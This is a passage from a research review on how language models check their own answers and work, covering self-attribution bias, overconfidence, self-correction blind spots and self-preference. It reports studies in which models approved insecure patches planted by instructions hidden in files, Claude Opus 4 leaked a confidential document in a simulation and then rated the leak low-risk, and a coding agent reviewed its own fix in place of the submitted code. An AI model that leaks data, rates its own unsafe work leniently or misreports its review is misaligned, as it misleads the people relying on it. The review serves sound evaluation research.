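Subtracting a model's accuracy at producing answers from its accuracy at checking them exaggerates how much easier checking is, because guessing gets half the verdicts right but almost never gives the score of a basketball game. The difference is largest for GPT 5.4 nano, which produced no right answers and judged answers less accurately than a coin toss would. After correction for guessing, the other five models still showed some ability to recognise facts.

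Recognizing a right answer can be useful even when a model often fails to produce it. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two friends remember a score differently, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each version separately. If its two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the right version 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2%. Otherwise it will accept both or reject both, and the friends will at least know to look the score up.

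More reasoning did not help the models produce these facts, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of right answers it accepted from 82% to 90%, but reduced the share of wrong answers it rejected from 64% to 61%. The models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. When checking answers about positions in the weekly Billboard chart, they were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than to reject another top-ten song.

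### An earlier study found no gap on trivia

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier study, came to a different conclusion about facts. The researchers had models answer each question 128 times and then judge each of their own answers. They kept the answers the model rated well and measured how much more often these were right than the full set. They called this gain the generation-verification gap.

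They expected no gain on trivia, because they thought that a model which had never learned a fact could neither produce it nor check it. For contrast, they used small Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models, with the gains in percentage points:

| Model size, in parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gain | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
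| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

When models kept only the answers they had approved, every model gained less than one point of accuracy on trivia. On Sudoku, the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy, and the smaller ones gained nothing. Checking a small Sudoku is simple in theory, but a model still has to go through the rows, columns and squares without losing track. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability for this. The same models could often improve their answers to school maths problems, perhaps because their training data included many examples of people checking maths.

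The comparison between trivia and Sudoku wasn't quite fair, because the models wrote out their reasoning when they checked Sudoku but gave one-word verdicts on trivia. The short format probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since one-word verdicts raised the Qwen-2 models' accuracy on school maths by two to five points. But the study doesn't show whether written reasoning would have helped with trivia, and all these models are now old.

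Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap was missing on trivia because the models had already learned these facts well enough to be as good at producing the answers as at checking them. But even the largest Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model may have learned some of the facts so well that it could do both, while others were so rare that it could do neither, with few in between.

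### Whose answer is the model checking?

A more important difference is where the candidate answers came from. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested candidates that someone else supplied, half of which were right. Song and colleagues had each model check only its own answers. If a model has wrongly learned that parliament passed a law in 1954, it will write 1954, and when asked to check the date it will rely on the same faulty memory, which hides the error. If someone else suggests the correct date, 1956, the model may recognise it even though it would not have produced it.

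In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly. They asked three open models about 1,700 obscure facts, such as who someone had married or which company made a vehicle, and collected about 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right, and chose the answer it rated highest. In a second version, they added the right answer to the list if the model had not produced it.

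| How the researchers chose the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| The classifier's favourite among the model's own answers | 23.7% |
| The classifier's favourite after adding any missing right answer | 32.0% |
| A perfect choice among the model's own answers | 44.3% |

Checking raised accuracy by 2.5 points when the classifier chose among the model's own answers, and by 10.8 points when the correct answer was added to the list. Some improvement is expected, because the classifier can't choose a correct answer that isn't on the list. But it still had to rate the added answer above all the wrong ones, and for 9% of the questions it did so even though the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts.

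The classifier also often failed to pick out a right answer when the model had produced one. At least one of the model's attempts was right for 44.3% of the questions (last row of the table). Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were lucky guesses rather than knowledge.

One of their questions asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW". When the researchers asked Gemma whether particular answers were true, it gave both "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" a 98% probability, so the confusion that caused the wrong answer also affected the check. The classifier ranked Volvo Buses first, which shows that the model's internal activity contained better information than the probabilities it gave. A company that relied on the model's own judgment would gain less than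 the table suggests.

### Ignorance or poor recall?

Many of these errors may be failures to recall stored facts rather than ignorance. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without time to reason, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when asked in other ways.

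The direction of a question made a large difference. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first concert but fail to name the famous band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. When given several possible answers, the models did just as well on these reversed questions as on ordinary ones. The fact was stored in the model, and seeing the right name was enough to retrieve it. This would explain why candidate answers from outside the model help so much.

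A model can sometimes produce the missing cue by reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. That is a better result than Davidson and colleagues got from more reasoning, but they compared low effort with medium effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Reasoning may also help more with a band's history, where recalling one fact can lead to another, than with a lottery number.

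For facts a model never learned, the original argument still holds. Kalai and colleagues formalize it mathematically, showing that a model's error rate when producing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether answers are valid. A model that misjudges 10% of answers should get at least about 20% wrong when it writes its own. A search engine would help with both tasks, and *VeriHarness* lists looking up a source as one way a model can catch an error it would otherwise repeat.

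### How far does this explain a difference between the two abilities?

If shared ignorance were the main obstacle, models should have trouble checking their own facts but not their own reasoning, where the evidence is on the page. Lu and colleagues provide a partial test. They compared 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often the answers approved by a checker were right than a model's answers overall. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a checker approves 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, then 83% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 23 points.

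Checking helped more on maths and logic problems than on questions that depended on knowledge. But models gained little from checking their own work on any kind of problem, and much more when a model from a different family checked it. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Missing knowledge can't explain this on a Sudoku, because the grid contains all the information needed to solve it.

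One reason may be that newer models check their work as they go. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that remains in Qwen3's answer may already have survived one check, so a second check by the same model is less likely to find it. A model could also miss its own errors because it reasons the same way when checking as when solving, even if it isn't lenient towards its own work.

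A model can also get worse when it is trained on errors it has approved. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on maths answers that the models themselves had approved. Within two or three rounds, checking brought almost no further gain, and one model became less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. This decline didn't happen when the researchers used the true answers to decide which of the model's answers to keep, which suggests that the model had been settling on mistakes it couldn't detect.

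Shared ignorance explains even less well why models fail to flag facts they may have wrong. Song and colleagues measured whether a model could choose the best of its answers to the same question, not whether it knew which questions it was likely to get wrong. Suppose a model gets one question right in all 128 attempts and another wrong in all 128, and is sure of the first set of answers and doubtful about the second. A user who saw those doubts would know which answer to look up. But the measured gain would be zero, because the model has no correct answer to the second question to choose.

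A model can therefore doubt an answer without knowing the right one, just as a person can be fairly sure that they have misremembered a phone number. Gekhman and colleagues also distinguish signs of uncertainty from knowledge of the fact. This distinction fits the earlier results on trivia, where models' confidence often separated right answers from wrong ones well, even though checking barely improved the answers. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't correct its answer, but it can often still warn that the answer may be wrong, unless it has learned something false and is sure of it.

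A similar obstacle may arise when a model judges the quality of its own summary. If it considers side effects minor when it writes the summary, it may also consider them minor when it checks it. None of these experiments tested this, but researchers could show the model a second summary, identical except that it mentions the fainting, and ask which would serve a doctor better. If the model chose the second, it would have the right standard but have failed to apply it, and a checklist might fix the problem. If it chose its own, asking it to check more carefully would probably not help.

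## Are models more lenient towards work they take to be their own?

Models often judge their work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it than when the same work is pasted into a new conversation. Researchers call this *self-attribution bias*. It raises models' confidence in facts as well as their ratings of finished work. It differs from the shared ignorance described in the last section because a model with this bias can often detect the fault when the same work seems to come from somewhere else.

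### How GPT-5 rated its own code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix a reported bug, and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and the researchers chose ones that a weaker model had failed to fix. They ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked.

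The model rated each patch in three settings:

- In a *fresh context*, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest who had written it.
- In the *same turn*, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.
- In the *previous turn* setting, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The paper gives detailed results for patches by GPT-5. The AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones.

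| Who rated GPT-5's code | Where the code appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Same turn | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Presented as Claude's own, same turn | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Presented as Claude's own, previous turn | 0.99 |

(The raters are the ones named in the caption of the paper's chart. A passage in the main text could be read as saying that Claude did all the rating.)

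When GPT-5 rated patches in a fresh context, it scored a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs. When it rated each patch in the same reply that it wrote the patch in, it made this mistake in about 11 of every 100. GPT-5 could therefore recognise its faulty patches, but did so less reliably when the conversation presented them as its own.

The ranking got worse because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. Part of the reason may be that a patch already rated nine out of ten has little room to rise. Khullar and colleagues also compare the bias to how people defend decisions they have committed to, and suggest that training models to behave consistently may distort their judgement. That would affect faulty work most, because rating a bad patch accurately contradicts having offered it as a solution, while rating a good one accurately does not.

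The bias can also make unsafe work look acceptable. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in program files to make models write insecure code, and kept only the patches where a model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulation where models handled a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 0 out of 10 for risk when it had just leaked the document, but 9 or 10 in a fresh context. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

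### Why a label has little effect and prewritten tests miss the bias

Telling a model that it had written a patch usually had little effect on its ratings. The researchers showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings in the three cases were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias came mainly from placing the patch where the model's own words would appear in the conversation.

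Even that often didn't make a model more lenient if it hadn't actually written the work. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches just as accurately when the conversation presented them as Claude's. When the researchers had models rate both their own and one another's patches, the ratings rose most when a model rated its own. The models seem to recognise their own work, although the experiments don't show how.

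This causes a problem for developers, who often test a checker on a fixed collection of good and bad work by people or other models. The checker might get an AUROC of 0.99 on such a test, even if the test presents the work as the checker's own. Its AUROC could then be only 0.89 on code it has just written, and the developer might have set the threshold for approving code based on the higher figure.

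Models are sometimes, but not always, more lenient towards prewritten text that appears in their own turn. They underestimated risks in a set of 200 prewritten computer tasks, half of which involved phishing or scam emails. But when the conversation presented a prewritten essay as the model's own, only three of the ten models rated it less harmful on average, and Gemma 3 27B rated it 2.4 points more harmful.

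Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason more before it rated insecure code did not consistently reduce the bias. However, Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, not the long sessions in which coding assistants now do much of their work.

### Confidence in facts

A similar bias affects factual uncertainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) studied six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each comes in a *base* version, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to answer users' requests. The researchers first tested how this further training affects calibration, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave each option.

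They also separated the effect of the training from the effect of the *chat format*, the hidden markers that show which words are the user's and which are the model's. These are averages for the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Chat-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Chat-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

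Chat training made the models more accurate but much worse calibrated. It accounted for about five-sixths of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format accounted for the rest. This is consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 finding of good calibration in models without chat training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest possible causes, citing earlier findings that the reward models used in chat training score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, and that training on people's preferences can lead a model to neglect alternative answers.

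The researchers then put the same answer either in the chat-trained model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options of every question, so three in four answers were wrong. The model expressed its confidence through P(True), as a percentage, or by choosing from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

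| Method | ECE, base model | ECE, answer in the model's turn | ECE, answer in the user's message | Extra confidence in the model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 15.8 points |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 18.1 points |
| Phrases | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 26.8 points |

Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, whichever method they used. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message. The calibration errors are so large partly because the models had to judge every option. If a model gave all four options 85% confidence, its average confidence would be 60 points above the 25% of options that are right.

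As with code, the increase could be large for wrong answers. Models gave some almost no confidence when the user supplied them, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. That inference might be sensible for an answer the model chose, but here the researchers chose the answers, including some the model would never have given.

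The bias also appeared on other kinds of question and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the model's turn.

| Method | Six open models, school maths | Six open models, common misconceptions | GPT-5.2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 19.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 10.1 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Phrases | 13.5 | 10.9 | 22.2 |

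The two prompts differed in wording as well as in where the answer was. When the answer was in the model's turn, the researchers asked about "your answer". Otherwise, they asked about "the answer". Khullar and colleagues' result suggests that such wording matters little, but they tested it on code and mostly with different models.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that used answers the model had really chosen. Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave a final answer, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma could see its first answer in half the conditions, and in the other half the answer was replaced with "xx". It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was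 visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it.

Some of this difference is harmless, because a model that can't see its earlier answer may make a different choice at random. But seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident in it, even though the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so a model might keep an answer when asked to reconsider but then abandon it too readily when someone disagreed.

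### The self-correction blind spot

A related weakness appears when nobody asks the model to check anything. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in answers to problems ranging from "What is 1 + 1?" to difficult maths. In one condition, the error was in the user's message and the model replied to it. In the other, the same error was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model could continue from there. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

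blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's own / success when the error is the user's)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 97.4% of school maths problems when the user had made the error, and 65.5% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these problems was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. A blind spot of 0% would mean that the model corrected both kinds of error equally often, and 100% would mean that it never corrected its own.

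Fourteen open models, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, had an average blind spot of 64.5% when they answered without a separate reasoning stage. Even on the simplest problems, the models corrected only half the errors in their own replies but 91% of those in the user's message, which shows that they could correct most of these errors.

Tsui attributes much of the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for chat models usually provide polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake that the writer then notices and corrects. In five common sets of chat training data, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large sets of examples written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

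After Llama 3.1 8B trained on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%, and its success at correcting its own errors in school maths rose from 2% to 36%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't help, but their task was different. Claude had to rate a patch that was already complete, whereas a reasoning model that continues an unfinished solution can correct it along the way.

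Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in their own turn and when it was in the user's. The difference was similar across sets of problems. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the pattern for a user's error raised its success on school maths from 2% to as much as 31%, while an equally large shift in a random direction had almost no effect. This was still well below the 65% it achieved when the error really was in the user's message, so this difference explains only part of the blind spot.

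Adding the word "Wait" after the error was much simpler and worked better, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" hardly changed the internal pattern that Tsui identified, so it seems to work in a different way, perhaps because text that follows the word often contains a correction. But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

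The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, most of which the models could easily correct. When Tsui showed three small models their own errors as if the user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is consistent with GPT-5's success at rating its own patches in a fresh context. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, and it only had to recognise that a patch was faulty, while the small models had to find the right answer.

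### Preferring one's own work to another's

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to choose its own output over someone else's. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model judges the same work differently only because the conversation presents it differently. Self-preference can be justified, since a model that wrote the best answer should choose it.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates deserved from undeserved self-preference by using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told who had written which. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time.

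But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models tended to do this more than weaker ones, although they were wrong less often. This may not be favouritism, because a model that takes 12 to be the correct answer will choose whichever solution ends in 12, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first.

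Medical advice has no such answer key. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. To allow for differences in quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

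If the other judges ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is 2 places. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and every model favoured its own answers. It was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest model, Qwen 3.8 27B.

Counting how often a model ranks its own answers above others can mislead, because its answers may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked its answers best. Low marks don't rule out favouritism, because a judge that marks everybody harshly can still prefer its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

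As with code, revealing who had written each answer had little effect. The bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for this comparison. The models may instead favour a familiar style, or answers that reflect their own view of what good advice includes. The study can't show whose rankings were right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. If a model correctly valued something that the other seven overlooked, that would also count as bias on this measure.

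### A source of error that both abilities share

In the evidence on both factual uncertainty (trivia and latitudes) and the judgement of finished work (patches), a model judged something more favourably because it appeared as the model's own. The two abilities therefore seem to share at least one source of error.

This conclusion rests mainly on separate studies of different models. Khullar and colleagues come closest to connecting them, because they also gave their models multiple-choice questions, including 1,200 on maths and science. The models tended to raise their rating of an option after choosing it, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with code. None of these studies measured both a model's confidence in the facts in a piece of work and its rating of that work as a whole.

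The evidence on finished work is also limited to ratings of whether code worked or an action was risky, and doesn't cover ratings of whether a text was clear or complete. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say it is an open question whether models are similarly overconfident on more subjective tasks. A model might well rate its summary of the drug trial more highly in the conversation where it wrote the summary, but nobody seems to have tested this.

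The two abilities can share a bias and still be distinct, but the bias can make comparisons between them unfair. If researchers asked about a summary's facts in a fresh context and about its quality in the original conversation, the model could appear worse at judging quality simply because of where they asked.

### Does a fresh context solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to have the model review its work in a new conversation. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a company's review tool that already does this, starting several AI reviewers without the history of the programmer's conversation with an assistant. The results for GPT-5's patches support the idea, with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context. Moving an answer to the user's message also reduced the calibration error of P(True) from 0.29 to 0.19, about halfway back to the base models' 0.10. The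 remaining error can't come from the answer's position in the conversation.

A direct test gave less impressive results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them under four conditions. The table shows percentages averaged over repeated runs. A finding counted as correct only if it matched a planted error.

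| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, with only the work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Original conversation, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh context, with the work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

A review in a fresh context was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh-context review beat every alternative. Song later found that it did so in only one of three runs, and excluded one run of single reviews because its records could not be verified. With that run included, the fresh-context review's advantage over a single review would still have been statistically significant.

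The test may have been unfair to either side. The reviews in the original conversation were in Korean and those in a fresh context were in English, but the software that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions of the errors. The errors were also planted, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest when a model judges work it has really produced, so a test with the model's own errors might show a larger benefit from a fresh context. When the planted error was missing content, as in the doctor's summary, the fresh reviews found 19% of the errors and the single reviews in the original conversation found 20%.

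A new conversation can't remove every reason a model misses its own mistakes. The medical judges favoured their own answers without seeing any conversation history or names. A new conversation also doesn't correct false beliefs that the model learned in training. For example, the translation models that Marashian and colleagues tested found few of their own errors even in new conversations.

A reviewer without the bias may also be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs from a benchmark. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%. The agent could run code and tried to in 171 cases. In 168 of these, it ran only its own corrected version instead of the program it was supposed to review, and it rejected the original every time.

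A new conversation also removes information that the reviewer may need. Song's reviewers did no better when they could see the original request, but many of the planted errors, such as a contradiction within a document, were visible without it. By contrast, a reviewer given only the doctor's summary could not find out that one in nine patients fainted. It would also need the trial report, and would need to be told that the reader was a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

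## Do the two abilities come apart?

A model may have low confidence in its wrong answers on one kind of task and high confidence in them on another. Such differences are common, but they don't establish that doubting a fact and judging a finished piece of work are separate abilities, because most tests compare one set of right-or-wrong questions with another. The results best fit the view that models use several signals, some of which carry over between tasks. These signals don't seem to divide neatly into some for facts and others for quality.

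### Speakers who know what they mean

People can know what they mean and still misjudge how well they have said it. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud and get a listener to understand one meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The researchers had warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives the results for 40 pairs. When speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, thinking the listener had misunderstood, in only 12% of cases.

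In another experiment, observers who knew the intended meaning listened to recordings of the speakers and did not systematically overestimate how much the listeners understood, so knowing the meaning was not enough to cause the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar suggests that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to recognise that their words are difficult to follow. Models are similarly lenient towards work they have just produced, although the causes may be unrelated.

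Kruger and colleagues found in five experiments (*Egocentrism over e-mail*, 2005) that writers also tend to overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. Two of the experiments suggest that this happens because people find it hard to set aside their own point of view. The audience may not notice the problem either. Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a Chinese dialect.

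Keysar and Henly's speakers had no facts to be unsure about, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who judge their knowledge well also judge their communication well. Liu and colleagues note that psychologists have long disputed whether self-monitoring is one ability or several. Some evidence for several abilities comes from people with damage to the front of the brain, whose self-monitoring got worse only in particular domains. Evidence for a single ability is harder to interpret, because if people's performance on two tasks is related, their self-monitoring on those tasks can look related too.

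### Twenty models in six domains

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six domains, including attention, social understanding and learning rules about invented objects. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. The main measure is

withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

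A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 50 points. A model that keeps or withdraws every answer scores zero.

Twelve of the 20 models behaved differently across domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 on learning rules and 93 on a set of tasks that included comparing numbers such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. GLM-5 scored zero on a test of confidence in factual claims and 59 on social understanding.

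These contrasts are weaker than they look because they depend on very few errors. Sonnet got 97.7% of the 88 number and rule-switching questions right, so it had only two wrong answers to withdraw. If it had kept one of them, its score would have fallen from 93 to 43. GLM-5 made about five errors on the social questions. Cacioli also asked each question only once, and moving the classification cut-offs by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

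Another way to look for a common ability is to see whether models that do well in one domain also do well in others. Cacioli used *Cronbach's alpha*, which in its standardised form is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of tests and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha was 0.54 for the six domains, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.16. Cacioli interprets this as a sign that self-monitoring is partly specific to each domain. But noisy scores would also correlate weakly, even if a single ability lay behind all six.

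Some models' scores reflect how readily they withdraw answers more than how well they can detect wrong ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although all its answers in four of the domains were right. Several Gemini models kept nearly all of theirs. A model that withdraws or keeps nearly everything could score zero even if it had a good internal sense of which answers were wrong.

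### Self-knowledge that does not combine

A model with a general sense of its own abilities should be able to apply what it knows about a skill to any task that needs it. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested this by measuring 11 models' accuracy in various domains, then giving them about 150 tasks that required those skills without naming them. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy in the relevant domain and its confidence on the task ranged from 0.02 to 0.18 across models. These are absolute values, so with 150 tasks, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.07. The models showed little transfer, but this may be because they failed to recognise which skill a task needed.

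Models also overrated themselves on tasks that combined two domains. In a test of 16 models on 112 such tasks, every model averaged above 73% confidence but was right less than 54% of the time. Part of this overconfidence may come from failing to multiply probabilities. If a model succeeds 70% of the time at each of two unrelated skills, it will succeed at both only 49% of the time. Without multiplying, even a model that judged each skill perfectly would be overconfident about the combined task. Summarising a drug trial also combines several skills, so a model could judge its facts and its prose accurately and still overrate the summary.

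*MIRROR* also tested whether models act on their self-knowledge. In simulated jobs, a model could do each part itself, use a tool or pass it on. Models attempted and failed 60% of the parts in their weak domains. Telling them their scores made no difference, but adding an instruction to use the scores reduced the figure to 51%. When software made the decision for them, it fell to 14%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because a model can't fail at a part it isn't allowed to attempt. A more realistic estimate is that the share of successful jobs rises from 37% to 47.5%, assuming that whoever takes over the work gets it right about half the time.

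Cacioli looked for a similar gap between judging an answer afterwards and asking for help beforehand. Across 20 models, the correlation between the two was 0.17, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.57, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at withdrawing wrong answers, but in the help-seeking test it answered 98.6% of the questions directly. Asking for hints would have gained it little, since it scored 91% of the points and a hint halved the credit for a question.

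These gaps are between knowing and acting, or between judging before and after answering. Both test batteries mark answers as right or wrong, so the gaps don't show whether a model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know is separate from its ability to recognize that it wrote something badly.

### Effort as a warning sign

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different tasks call for different kinds of self-assessment. Twelve models completed 38 tasks, from chess problems and coding to recognising emotions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated the effort involved, its understanding, its ability, how pleasant the task was, its self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals.

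Models' ratings of effort and ability usually predicted success better than their confidence did, with higher effort predicting failure. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on task difficulty and model type. The advantage also appeared when models could skip questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score for skipping questions it would have got wrong was 0.49 when it first considered its confidence and 0.59 when it first considered the effort.

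Effort was most often the best predictor for complex reasoning, while ability and confidence were better predictors for questions that mainly required recall. This makes sense, because recalling a date takes little effort whether or not the date is right.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that failures were harder to predict on subjective tasks than on tasks with one objectively correct answer, and that difficulty did not explain the gap. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that judging quality is the same ability applied to harder material. But the researchers controlled for difficulty only by dividing tasks into "standard" and "hard", so difficulty could still vary widely within each group. When they looked at reasoning tasks alone, models' failures were easier to predict on the easier tasks. Also, three AI models sorted the tasks into types, and they agreed only moderately.

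A less reliable answer key could produce the same gap. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it assigns higher confidence to every right answer than to any wrong one. If the key mismarks a random 20% of the answers, the model's measured AUROC will be 0.80 instead of 1. Keys for subjective tasks are more likely to contain disputable judgments, so a model's self-knowledge could appear worse on those tasks just because the marking is less reliable.

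Another of their results is evidence for a common ability. The ratings fell into two groups, one about competence and the other about feelings. Ratings of effort, ability and understanding may therefore reflect much the same judgement, even though each is most useful on different tasks.

### Does a sign of factual error also reveal poor work?

If one mechanism served both abilities, a signal that predicts factual errors should also identify poor summaries, translations and programs. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests this with a score that combines how much a model's own answers vary with how much different models disagree. The score predicted errors on most sets of factual questions and tended to be higher for poorer translations.

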